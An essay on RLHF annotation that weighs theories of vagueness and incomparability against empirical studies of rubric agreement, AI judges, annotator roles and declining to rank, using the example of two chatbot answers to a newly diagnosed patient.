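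A defender of vagueness can reply that the same thing happens with baldness. After everyone agrees to count Statham as bald, he is still a borderline case in the old sense. We don't ask about that sense because nothing depends on it, whereas a good deal depends on what the patient reads. Constantinescu has similarly suggested that stipulation fails in hard cases because they are evaluative. Chang answers that he needs to explain why vagueness should behave differently in evaluative cases, and that vagueness seems to add nothing to the explanation if stipulation can't resolve it.

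An account does seem available, though. "More helpful" guides what a chatbot should send people, and deciding how to use a word, even a vague one, can't by itself give a reason to send one answer instead of another. An epistemicist can also explain why the question stays open, since the true weight may be 0.45 and the team may have got it wrong. So Chang's argument counts against treating the choice of a weight as a mere choice of words, but it doesn't show that A and B are on a par.

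### Clarifying a criterion or replacing it

A rubric clarifies a criterion if it gives annotators a fact that already determined which answers met the criterion. Suppose the developers always meant "helpful to the person who asked", and this patient wrote that she wants to know everything. Then perhaps only weights from 0.55 to 0.6 are reasonable, and A scores higher at all of them. An annotator who gave gentleness half the weight would have misunderstood the task.

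A rubric replaces the old criterion, rather than clarifying it, if nothing about that criterion favoured the rubric's weights over the alternatives. A team can check this by asking why a different weight would have been wrong. The rubric is probably a clarification if the reason comes from the patient's request or the developers' instructions, but it is a replacement if the only reason is that the team had to pick something.

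A rubric can produce a ranking that the original criterion did not contain. A weight of 0.6 puts A first and a weight of 0.4 puts B first, so if each ranking showed what the old criterion contained, A would have been both more and less helpful than B. Broome can accept that the ranking is new, because on his view it wasn't true that A was more helpful, or that B was, before someone chose a weight. Success with a rubric is therefore no evidence that the problem was vagueness rather than incomparability.

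### Changing one's mind

Broome's last argument concerns successive choices. Sartre's student chooses to stay with his mother rather than take a fairly safe journey to join the Free French. The next day the safe route has closed, and he chooses a more dangerous journey over staying, though he could have had the safe one. If staying is incomparable with both journeys, each choice was permissible and it is hard to say where he went wrong. If the comparisons are vague, then on every sharpening either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous one. So at least one choice was wrong, although it may be indeterminate which. Broome thinks this is the right result.

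Chang thinks it is the wrong one. She calls such a loss "normative leakage" and thinks people can rationally change direction even when they lose something by it. For instance, someone might turn down a banking career and later take a banking job without the bonus. In her view, people are free to change direction in this way when they face hard choices.

The labels can show the same pattern. An annotator might pick B over A+, a version of A that scores 0.3 higher on completeness, on Monday and then pick A over B on Thursday. Any weight that puts B ahead of A+ also puts it ahead of A, so on Broome's view at least one of the labels is wrong. If several priorities are permissible, each label could reflect a permissible preference, but she must have changed her priorities between the two days.

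Chang's defence of changing direction is convincing for careers, where people are deciding about their own lives. It is less convincing for the annotator, who is helping to decide how a model will respond to strangers. A team can reasonably want her to apply the same priorities on both days, even if neither set is mistaken.

### An application to AI development

Dobbe and colleagues apply these theories to the design of AI systems. They present epistemicism, semantic indeterminism and incomparability as three approaches to vagueness, then adopt a fourth position from Chang, which they call intuitive comparability. It holds that people can make sensible trade-offs between values that have no common unit. They use this position to think about AI safety and don't claim that it is the best philosophical view. In their example, someone who is trying to lose weight chooses between a banana and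 a donut. Her diet makes the banana the better choice, so the example isn't a case of parity and shows only that people can rank options by a goal.

A larger difficulty with combining the two ideas is that Chang offers parity as an alternative to vagueness, whereas Dobbe and colleagues apply parity to "safety", a term they consider vague.

Their account is more useful for finding the points in development where somebody has to make such a choice. They discuss who should make face recognition robust, as well as the dispute over what it should protect. Cities could reform their institutions to cope with the tools, or engineers could refine the tools until cities can rely on them, and the choice affects whether officials or engineers are responsible for failures. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that a numerical threshold can settle such questions. They want developers to keep revising a system's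 boundaries and design in response to qualitative feedback, and to give people ways to object before, during and after any commitment to particular values. They also warn that a model's parameters and training data limit which rankings of values it can encode. A reward model that gives each answer one score is a clear example.

The notion of commitment comes from Chang, who thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a new reason to choose it. Dobbe and colleagues treat new development criteria, chosen where communities clash, as reasons of this kind. It is doubtful that Chang's idea extends from a person to a developer. Someone who commits herself to caring for her mother gives herself a reason to stay, but a company that commits itself to frankness is deciding how other people will hear about their illnesses, and its commitment doesn't obviously give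 them a reason to want frankness. Giving patients a way to object would partly answer this worry. It would also be worth doing on Broome's view, since the company chose one of many admissible weights.

### What each position predicts about annotators

Suppose annotators judge well and say what they think. The four positions then predict the following about A and B.

| Position | Before the rubric | With completeness weighted at 0.6 | Is a rival rubric with a weight of 0.4 mistaken? |
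|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | They hesitate because they don't know the true weight | They agree that A fits the rubric better | At least one of the two rubrics is |
| Vagueness | They hesitate because the word doesn't fix the weight | They agree that A fits the rubric better | No, it makes the same word exact in another way |
| Incomparability or parity | They hesitate because neither answer is better and they aren't equal | They agree that A fits the rubric better | Both are, if they claim to show which answer is more helpful |
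| Several permissible priorities | They hesitate, or choose confidently but differently | They agree that A fits the rubric better | No, it expresses another reasonable priority |

Agreement under the rubric therefore doesn't help distinguish the positions, but new information helps a little. If annotators learn what the patient asked for and then agree without being given a weight, the original pair was probably underspecified. If they still hesitate with all the facts and instructions, any of the four explanations could be right.

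The positions differ on what annotators should say after they have used the rubric. A team could ask them whether answer A would really help the patient more, and ask people who have agreed to count a borderline man as bald whether he really is bald. If people kept treating the question about helpfulness as open but not the one about baldness, that would give some support to Chang's contrast. Including unimportant pairs, such as two summaries of a routine meeting, would help to show whether the question about helpfulness seems open only because annotators are worried about the stakes.

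If annotators report that a question remains after they apply the rubric, that is only weak support for Chang, because Chang's claim is about whether the comparison is settled, not whether people feel that it is. If they report that nothing is left to ask, that is only weak evidence against Chang. An annotator who has applied the 0.6 rubric to five hundred pairs may have started to use "helpful" in the rubric's sense, and would then give this report even if Chang is right.

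## What a clearer rubric settles

When a team rewrites its rubric and agreement rises, its annotators have probably started to apply the same rule. They may also have found out which answer is more helpful, but that depends on how the rewrite produced the agreement.

A clearer rubric could raise agreement about the two answers to the patient in four ways. It could resolve an ambiguity by stating that "helpful" means informative, not supportive. It could supply a missing instruction, such as to judge on behalf of the person who asked. It could split helpfulness into completeness and gentleness and ask for a score on each. Or it could stipulate weights, such as 0.6 for completeness and 0.4 for gentleness.

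Resolving the ambiguity or supplying the missing instruction tells annotators which question to answer, but they still have to judge the answers themselves. If they then agree that answer A is better than answer B, their agreement is evidence about the two answers. Splitting the criterion into parts produces a ranking only if one answer is better on at least one part and worse on none. Annotators could all agree that A scores 8 on one part and 4 on the other, while B scores 5 and 7, and still not know which is more helpful.

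If the rubric also sets weights for combining those scores into a ranking, annotators who agree on the scores will necessarily agree on the winner. This kind of agreement is easy to get. Annotators told to pick the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet would agree almost every time, but nobody would conclude that the answer they picked was more helpful.

A stipulated weight can still match a view annotators already shared. To check, the team could ask annotators, before showing them any rubric, how much completeness matters compared with gentleness for a newly diagnosed patient. If nearly everyone gives completeness more than half the weight, a rubric that weights it at 0.6 roughly matches their view. If their weights vary widely on both sides of 0.5, the rubric introduces a view they didn't share.

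Sometimes the criteria already have weights before anyone judges an answer. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present software for grading with rubrics and test it on 1,240 student answers to four chemistry exam questions. Teaching assistants had marked these answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria, but the raw data didn't include how many points each criterion was worth. For three of the questions, a regression recovered weights close to whole numbers that explained at least 98% of the variation in the students' scores. For the fourth, it explained only 54%, partly because the assistants had given some students full marks without going through the criteria. The regression worked well where the assistants had followed a points scheme, but no such scheme exists for "helpful" until someone writes one.

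### Agreement on explicit criteria

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set for reward models in which every comparison has its own written criterion. The outputs include text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators examined two outputs, wrote a specific criterion for comparing them, and marked one output as better or both as equivalent. Three annotators labelled each sample, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.701. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for drawing conclusions.

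The figure is respectable, but it can't show that explicit criteria raised agreement, because nobody labelled the same outputs without them. The annotators were also three of the paper's authors, all doctoral students in computer science, so they probably shared an understanding of the task that hired annotators would lack.

The team also removed 23% of the samples because their criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not reach a consensus. This left 3,725 comparisons out of about 6,000. It is unclear whether the alpha of 0.701 includes the samples without a consensus. Those samples would be the most useful for studying incomparability, since people disagreed even with an explicit criterion.

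Annotators who write a criterion while looking at two outputs can also choose a criterion that separates the two. For the patient, annotators would agree on A if asked "Which answer covers more of the possible complications?" and on B if asked "Which answer is less likely to frighten her?" Both are good questions, but agreement on them doesn't settle which answer is more helpful.

To build the training data that accompany the test set, Jin and colleagues took pairs of outputs from existing datasets and had GPT-4o invent a user preference that would support one output or the other, together with the matching label. Other models then checked that the label fitted the preference. The same two outputs can therefore receive either label, depending on the preference GPT-4o invents. A reward model trained on these data learns to score outputs relative to a stated preference. That is a sensible goal,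 but it doesn't determine which preference the model should use when the user hasn't stated one.

### Splitting a criterion into parts

A checklist replaces one difficult judgment with many easier ones. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by having two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply checklists to research reports from three AI systems. The benchmark has 65 questions and 931 yes-or-no criteria, about 14 per question. Its designers gave each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (supporting) or 3 (core).

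The judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts (21.5%). Rao and Callison-Burch used keywords to sort the criteria by what they require, so one criterion can belong to several types.

| What the criterion requires | Verdicts compared | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| A mention of something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| An explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
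| A comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| A list of items | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

The evidence that concrete criteria are easier to agree on than evaluative ones is mixed. Criteria about critical analysis caused more disagreement than criteria about listing items, but only 27 verdicts concerned lists. "Depth", which sounds vague, had the lowest disagreement rate of all, while criteria about quantities had the highest, again in a small sample. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the figures are descriptive and don't show that rewriting a criterion would make it more reliable. The figures also come from AI judges and may not apply to people.

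In 75% of the disputed verdicts, Gemini marked a report as meeting the criterion and Claude did not. This suggests that the judges applied different thresholds for a pass. Splitting a vague criterion into parts can still leave borderline cases in each part.

Agreement on checklist items also didn't bring much agreement on rankings. The two judges gave the same verdict on an item 78.5% of the time, but they put the three reports in the same order for only 15 of the 65 questions, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Averaged over all the questions, both judges ranked the three systems identically. But a preference label records the ranking of particular answers, so a team that reports only agreement on checklist items may overstate how reliable its labels are.

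### Rubrics against direct comparison

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts recognise quality better with a rubric or by comparing answers. They had 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the three in pairs, but not both.

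Lawyers picked the output from the higher level in 66.9% of direct comparisons. Rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. A direct comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score. When Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments for each task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling makes the gap look larger than it was for a single judgment, because combining about 17 comparisons that each modestly favour the right answer usually produces the right order.

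The rubrics did poorly largely because the two outputs often tied, receiving the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. This fits the view that experts recognise some qualities that they find hard to list in advance. A rubric for the patient's question might give one point each for covering the course of the disease, the complications and the side effects. If it has no item for inviting questions, that quality gets a weight of zero, though perhaps nobody intended this.

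But the intended order was almost the same as the order by length. The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the direct comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers had replaced the weaker output with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, then length explains the whole 26.7-point drop. Half of the drop, or 13.3 points, comes from losing the advantage of being longer, and the other half comes from becoming the shorter output. That advantage was therefore about 66% of the excellent output's original 20.3-point lead over chance.

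As Yang and colleagues point out, a longer legal analysis may be longer because it contains more, so this isn't necessarily a bias. Still, the follow-up weakens the claim that direct comparison detects quality that rubrics miss. Agreement between lawyers was also moderate at best under both methods. Reliability was 0.442 for the 206 cases in which more than one lawyer scored the same output with the rubric. In direct comparisons, a lawyer chose the same quality level as the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, though they had usually seen different versions of the outputs.

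### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Perhaps the rubrics in these studies were poor, or the annotators needed more training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses by four language models to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. The rubric had eight factors, each with a written description for every point on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences.

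The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
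| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

These figures come from ratings of single responses, not comparisons between two. If one rater is consistently stricter than another, both measures count that as disagreement, but a pairwise label would not record it. The psychiatrists might therefore have agreed more often about which of two responses was better.

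Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and concluded that the three held different clinical philosophies. Expert A put safety first and generally gave high marks to any response that avoided active harm. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and saw a safe but cold response as a failure. Expert C stressed culture and context, and gave the lowest ratings overall. Since a model can't determine how isolated a user is or whom she can turn to, Expert C wanted it to state its limits openly.

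The experts disagreed most about boundaries. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses and reserved high marks for those that reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A rated 4.

Jafari and colleagues seem only half right to describe this as a conflict of values that no rubric could resolve. Adding one sentence to the rubric, such as "Give at least a 4 only if the response states that it comes from an AI", would probably have removed most of the disagreement in the scores. The higher reliability would have shown that the psychiatrists could all spot a disclaimer, but they would still have disagreed about whether an AI ought to include one every time.

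Some of the disagreement may also have come from missing facts about the patient. Expert B said that the same response could suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater might be imagining a different person. A description of the patient could have settled some of those cases without favouring anyone's philosophy, though the study didn't test this.

The evidence for three coherent philosophies also has weak points. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later interprets Expert C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the harm factors as a sign that this expert saw more harm than the others did. If 5 meant the least harm, Expert C found the responses safer than the others did, which doesn't fit the account of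 a uniformly demanding rater. Each philosophy is also represented by only one psychiatrist, so it is hard to distinguish from that person's scoring habits.

The psychiatrists also didn't always rate the parts of the rubric independently. Their ratings for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so they were barely distinguishing the two. The correlation between empathy and boundaries was 0.901 for Expert B, 0.397 for Expert A and 0.051 for Expert C. A weighted sum of highly correlated scores may count one overall impression several times.

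Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training or discussing disputed cases would help. They argue that either would pressure experts to conform and force one of them to give up a defensible view. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical framework before they start and storing it with each rating. A developer could then see that safety-first raters favoured one response and engagement-centred raters another, and would have to choose openly between the two approaches. A developer who averages the ratings is also making a choice, but the result may match nobody's view of good care.

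### What filtering hides

A team can also get high agreement by keeping only the pairs on which people agree. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions this way. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer, and a program or a language model scored the candidate answers. The team paired answers only if the better one scored at least 10% higher and ranked in the top half. A person then checked each pair against the rubric, and the team kept it only if that person preferred the higher-scoring answer.

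Each step removes pairs that would be informative about hard comparisons. The required score gap excludes answers that the rubric scores almost equally, like A and B at equal weights. The last step excludes pairs where a person read the same rubric and reached a different conclusion. These disagreements could reveal a scoring error, a vague item or a quality the rubric left out, but the published pairs don't show how common the disagreements were. The people who checked the pairs also used the rubric, so their agreement shows that they could apply it but doesn't show that it captured good legal work.

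People still disagreed on some pairs. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, they agreed about 79% of the time when they could mark a tie, and about 84% when ties were left out. A high score on this set shows that a reward model can rank fairly clear pairs, but not whether it scores pairs that divide lawyers just as confidently.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies asked people to judge the same pairs first under a vague criterion and then under a clearer one. That comparison would show most directly how much a clearer rubric settles. In the follow-up to JudgmentBench, returning lawyers judged matched pairs twice, but the researchers had changed one of the answers, not the criterion.

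The closest results come from AI judges. Huang and colleagues had five language models judge the same pairs with and without the reference answer. Seeing the reference answer raised their accuracy by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points. On tasks such as predicting the sentence or outcome of a case, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. On drafting legal documents, three models improved and two got worse. This is roughly what one would expect if missing facts are a common obstacle when a question has a definite answer, and a less common one when quality depends on trade-offs. But the team had based its rubrics on the reference answers, so the judges also saw the source of the labels.

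Rao and Callison-Burch tested clarification by example. They had Gemini 3 Flash make 819 decisions about the chemistry answers twice, first without examples and then with five that showed the correct verdicts. The examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but making 32 correct ones wrong.

An experiment could start with pairs of answers that human annotators find hard to compare. After a first round of judgments, the researchers would randomly divide the annotators into four groups. The first would receive more facts about the user, the second a rubric that weights completeness at 0.6, the third a rubric that weights it at 0.4, and the fourth nothing new. Everyone would then judge the same pairs again. The fourth group's results would show how much practice alone raises agreement. If extra facts alone produced agreement, the original task was probably underspecified.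 If annotators within each rubric group agreed strongly, but the two groups chose opposite answers, the agreement came from the weights.

### Who may set the weight

If the facts are known and only a stipulated weight will produce a ranking, whether the developer may choose that weight depends on why it consulted annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to decide, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the system should behave.

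Under extension, the correct label is the one the developer would have chosen, so the developer can overrule annotators freely. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators based on agreement with their own labels.

When annotators' judgments serve as evidence, by contrast, a developer who ignores them is being irrational. Annotators need relevant knowledge if they are providing evidence about a fact, and should usually be a representative sample of a community if they are providing evidence about what it prefers. Coyne puts early work at Anthropic in this category. The researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter annotators by agreement.

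Annotators' authority depends on who they are, not on whether they are right. Coyne thinks a single annotator has none, but a random or representative group could act as a small legislature if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Such a group could settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

For the two answers to the patient, the roles lead to different questions and different limits on the developer.

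| Role of the annotators | What to ask them | May the developer set the weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer fits our policy on talking to patients? | Yes, because the labels should record the developer's own choice |
| Evidence about facts | Which answer will patients understand and remember better? | It may choose the outcome to ask about, but not the finding |
| Evidence about preferences | Which answer would most patients want? | No, because a set weight would overwrite the views it wants to measure |
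| Authority | Which answer should the chatbot send? | No, because the annotators are there to decide this |

The distinction matters most when no fact determines which answer is more helpful. If A and B are incomparable, or the meaning of "more helpful" leaves their order open, annotators can't supply evidence about which one is more helpful. A developer can still set a policy on which answer the chatbot should send, or a representative group can vote on it, but neither should present the result as a finding that one answer is more helpful.

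High agreement is a useful check on whether annotators are following the developer's policy or detecting a fact. But when they report their own preferences or vote on what the system should do, they may disagree for good reasons. A developer who then drops the pairs of responses they disagree on discards some of the judgments it asked for.

Coyne describes several ways teams mix up the roles, such as leaving the instructions so open that annotators don't know whose standard to apply. OpenAI's annotators, for instance, had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could have judged by company policy, community standards or their own convictions. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why agreement is often low. If so, a sentence that tells annotators whose view to give could raise agreement without setting weights for the criteria.

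A developer can also misdescribe what its annotators did. If it gives psychiatrists a rubric that weights completeness at 0.6 and then announces that psychiatrists prefer frank answers, it attributes its own choice to them. Coyne warns that responsibility for a harmful answer may then appear to shift to the annotators, although the developer kept control.

His main recommendation is to separate the dimensions of a task and choose a suitable role for each. Doctors could judge whether A and B are accurate and complete, and patients could report how the tone affects them. This would work well for each dimension, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh completeness against gentleness. A representative group seems better suited to that decision than a panel of doctors, who aren't trained to judge how much distress a stranger should accept in return for more information.

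### Principles that conflict

Some rubrics give annotators a list of principles instead of weights. "Be open about risks" favours A, and "Avoid needless distress" favours B. If the rubric doesn't rank the principles, annotators have discretion, and two people can follow it carefully and choose different answers. Adding more principles may not help, since each new one can conflict with the others.

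A strict order of priority would remove the discretion, but if openness always came first, annotators would have to prefer a brutal answer to a kind one whenever the brutal one disclosed one more trivial risk. A team could instead allow discretion and ask annotators to record which principle decided each close case. It would then know whether a vote split because annotators read the same principle differently or because they prioritized different principles.

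With an AI judge, the discretion passes to a model. In constitutional AI, developers choose written principles and a language model applies them to rank outputs. Coyne describes this as a mixture of roles, because the principles express the developers' preferences while the model draws on its training text to apply them. When two principles conflict, the model may therefore make a trade-off that nobody chose on purpose. In a variant, collective constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles instead. That gives the principles a better claim to authority, but the model still resolves conflicts between them unless the group has also ranked them.

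### One overarching criterion

*Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to training one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmfulness and then combining their scores. The post starts from Chang's point that people can compare two options even when the values involved have no common unit. Helpfulness and harmlessness may have no common unit, but refusing to explain how to build a bomb is clearly better for humanity than explaining it. The post therefore proposes asking annotators which response they prefer "with respect to benefiting humanity" and training a single model on their choices.

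One advantage of the proposal is that a person can give completeness more weight for a patient about to choose a treatment than for one who received the diagnosis an hour ago, whereas a fixed formula applies the same trade-off everywhere. According to the post, a formula will generalise badly to situations its designers didn't foresee.

But each annotator still has to apply her own weights to answer the overarching question, and she may not know which ones she used. "Benefiting humanity" is at least as vague as "helpful", and it gives no obvious guidance on how to talk to one frightened person. The bomb example is easy because one response is so much worse. The post also assumes that one option is always better than the other or equal to it, so it sets aside the possibility that A and B are incomparable on the overarching criterion too.

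A reader replying to the post doubts that any major developer combines separate scores regardless of context. The reader suggests that Anthropic trains on a mixture of specialised datasets, which lets the model learn trade-offs that vary from case to case. The reader adds that everyone would like to use "beneficial for humanity" as the goal, but nobody has access to it yet.

A team could ask annotators which answer they prefer overall and also have them score both answers for completeness and gentleness. With enough pairs, a regression could estimate how much weight each quality carried in the overall choices, much as Rao and Callison-Burch recovered the points in the chemistry exam. If one set of weights predicted nearly all the choices, the annotators would have shared an unwritten trade-off, which a rubric could then state. If the best-fitting weights differed between annotators or between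 kinds of patient, a single set of weights in the rubric would hide those differences.

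## Letting annotators say that they cannot rank

If annotators may decline to rank a pair, the developer has to decide what a declined pair means. Ties are usually either deleted or counted as half a win for each side, and both methods gave the wrong totals in an experiment where people could decline to choose between two patients.

### Coin flips and kidneys

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed people 15 pairs of invented patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of child dependants. One group of 62 could choose either patient or "flip a coin", and another group of 60 had to choose a patient. In every pair, both groups gave more votes to the same patient.

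The group that had to choose gave this majority patient 751 of its 900 votes, or 83%. The other group cast 581 votes for the majority patient and 74 for the minority patient, and flipped the coin 275 times. Deleting the coin flips assumes that the people who flipped would have split in the same way as the people who chose, and gives the majority patient 89%. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient assumes that they would have split evenly, and gives 77%. McElfresh and colleagues compared each figure with the 83% in a chi-squared test and rejected both assumptions (p < 0.01). The test treats the votes as independent although each person cast 15 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

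If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the majority patient under a forced choice. So people who declined to choose still leaned the way most others did. On one question, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, although 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient.

Some of these people could probably rank the patients but didn't want to act on the ranking. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most flip a coin when that is an option. They can see who drinks less, but may not think that one drink should decide who gets a kidney. A coin flip is also a fair way to allocate a kidney, whereas annotators comparing two chatbot answers have nothing to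 allocate. The rate of coin flips, 30% of all responses, is therefore a poor guide to how often annotators would decline to compare answers for helpfulness.

The question-by-question results support the earlier distinction between hesitation and disagreement. Across the 15 questions, the size of the minority in the group that had to choose barely correlates with the number of coin flips in the other group. (The published table lists 2 coin flips for the first question, but the totals require 26.) Fifteen questions is a small sample, but the result is evidence against using split votes as a substitute for an opt-out button.

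### Competing explanations of indecision

McElfresh and colleagues then tested why people decline. They gave 40 random pairs of patients to each of 132 people who could flip a coin, and the same pairs to 132 people who could not. They left out 26 people in the coin-flip group who never used the coin.

Each of their models assumes that a person values each patient as a weighted sum of the patient's three features and has a threshold for declining. The models differ in what the person compares with the threshold. The researchers fitted every model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. They also tested an ordinary choice model, random choice and a small neural network as baselines.

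| Model: the person declines when ... | Best for, could flip (106 people) | Best for, had to choose (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| the patients' values are close | 29 | 26 |
| the patients' values are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| both patients have a high value | 22 | 1 |
| both patients have a low value | 8 | 1 |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Baseline: ordinary choice model | 5 | 4 |
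| Baseline: random choice | 1 | 6 |
| Baseline: neural network | 30 | 61 |

No model fit everyone. Among the explanations of indecision, closeness in value was the best fit for the most people who could choose to flip a coin, followed by both patients having a high value. Even so, the closeness model fit only modestly, giving a typical person's actual answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The neural network was the best fit for slightly more people, but for a typical person who could flip a coin it did worse than guessing, because it had nearly memorized the 20 training answers.

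The second column of results shows that forced choices reveal little about why people hesitate. The models assume that people who can't decline go through the same process as those who can, but when they would have declined, they either draw again until they get a definite answer or pick at random. If so, the same explanations should do well in both groups. But the model on which people decline because both patients have a high value was the best for 22 people who could decline and only one who had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may decide differently when they can't decline, or that their modelling assumptions may be wrong.

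The conflict model, the explanation closest to incomparability, did badly. It assumes that a person declines unless one patient is better on every feature by at least the threshold. The idea comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992), who found that people have trouble deciding when neither option is better in every way. But this version is very strict. In the random pairs, one patient would be younger, drink less and have more dependants only about 13% of the time. Unless the threshold allows some disadvantages, the model predicts that people almost always decline, whereas most people can weigh a few years of age against an extra drink. The model's failure is evidence against this strict rule, but it is little evidence about whether people decline when they face a trade-off they can't resolve.

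McElfresh and colleagues also link closeness in value to Chang's parity, which is a mistake, because two things on a par can be very different.

### AI judges that rarely decline

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. Each model went through 14 pairs of patients 60 times.

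When the models had to choose, they almost always chose the same patient each time. People picked the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, and the models did so in 0.2% to 6%. Dickerson and colleagues then added the option to flip a coin, which the models rarely used. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people did. The researchers also tried replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected some models slightly, but all of them still rarely declined to choose.

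One could object that 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people, and that some individuals are decisive too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed system often answers everyone's questions, so its answers should be compared with the range of answers that people give. This is a good reply if the model stands in for a group of annotators, as an AI judge usually does.

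Training on human answers made the models decline more often, but mostly on the wrong pairs. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, none of which had declined before, on 3,960 decisions from the larger kidney survey. Afterwards the models declined often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a choice. They also failed to decline in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. For comparison, if people decline on 30% of pairs, a model that declines at random is wrong 70% of the times it declines. The models were given only the patient descriptions, not who was answering, so they couldn't learn that some people flip the coin far more than others.

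If an AI judge rarely uses a "can't rank" option, that therefore doesn't show that the pairs were easy to rank. Running the judge many times and looking for split votes may not reveal the hard pairs either, since the models rarely contradicted themselves. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and were making a moral decision, so a team should test its own judge on pairs that people have declined to rank.

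### Conflict and indifference within one person

Annotators can decline to rank two options because they have little reason to prefer either or because they have strong reasons for both. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model the first state as indifference and the second as conflict. They assume that a person has several priorities, each of which ranks the options completely, but may be unable to combine them into one ranking. In their example, a person is conflicted if a runaway trolley will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers, and indifferent if it will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.

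The model adds up the evidence for each option separately:

evidence for A = sum of (weight × advantage) over the priorities that favour A

evidence for B = sum of (weight × advantage) over the priorities that favour B

If the total of the two sums is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is above the threshold but the difference between the sums is a small share of it, she is in conflict. Otherwise, she ranks the option with more evidence first.

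In the patient's case, A leads B by 3 points on completeness and B leads A by 3 on gentleness. If each criterion has a weight of one half, the evidence for each answer is 1.5, so the total is 3 and the difference is 0. For two nearly identical replies, one of which scores 0.1 higher on completeness, the total is only 0.05. If a total below 0.5 counts as indifference and a ranking requires a difference of at least 20% of the total, the annotator is in conflict over A and B but indifferent between the two similar replies. A reward model that records only the difference would put both pairs close to zero.

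The conflict also remains after a small improvement to A. Adding 0.3 to A's completeness raises the evidence for A to 1.65, but the difference is still less than 5% of the total. A ranks first only when its completeness reaches 9.5, where the evidence is 2.25 against 1.5.

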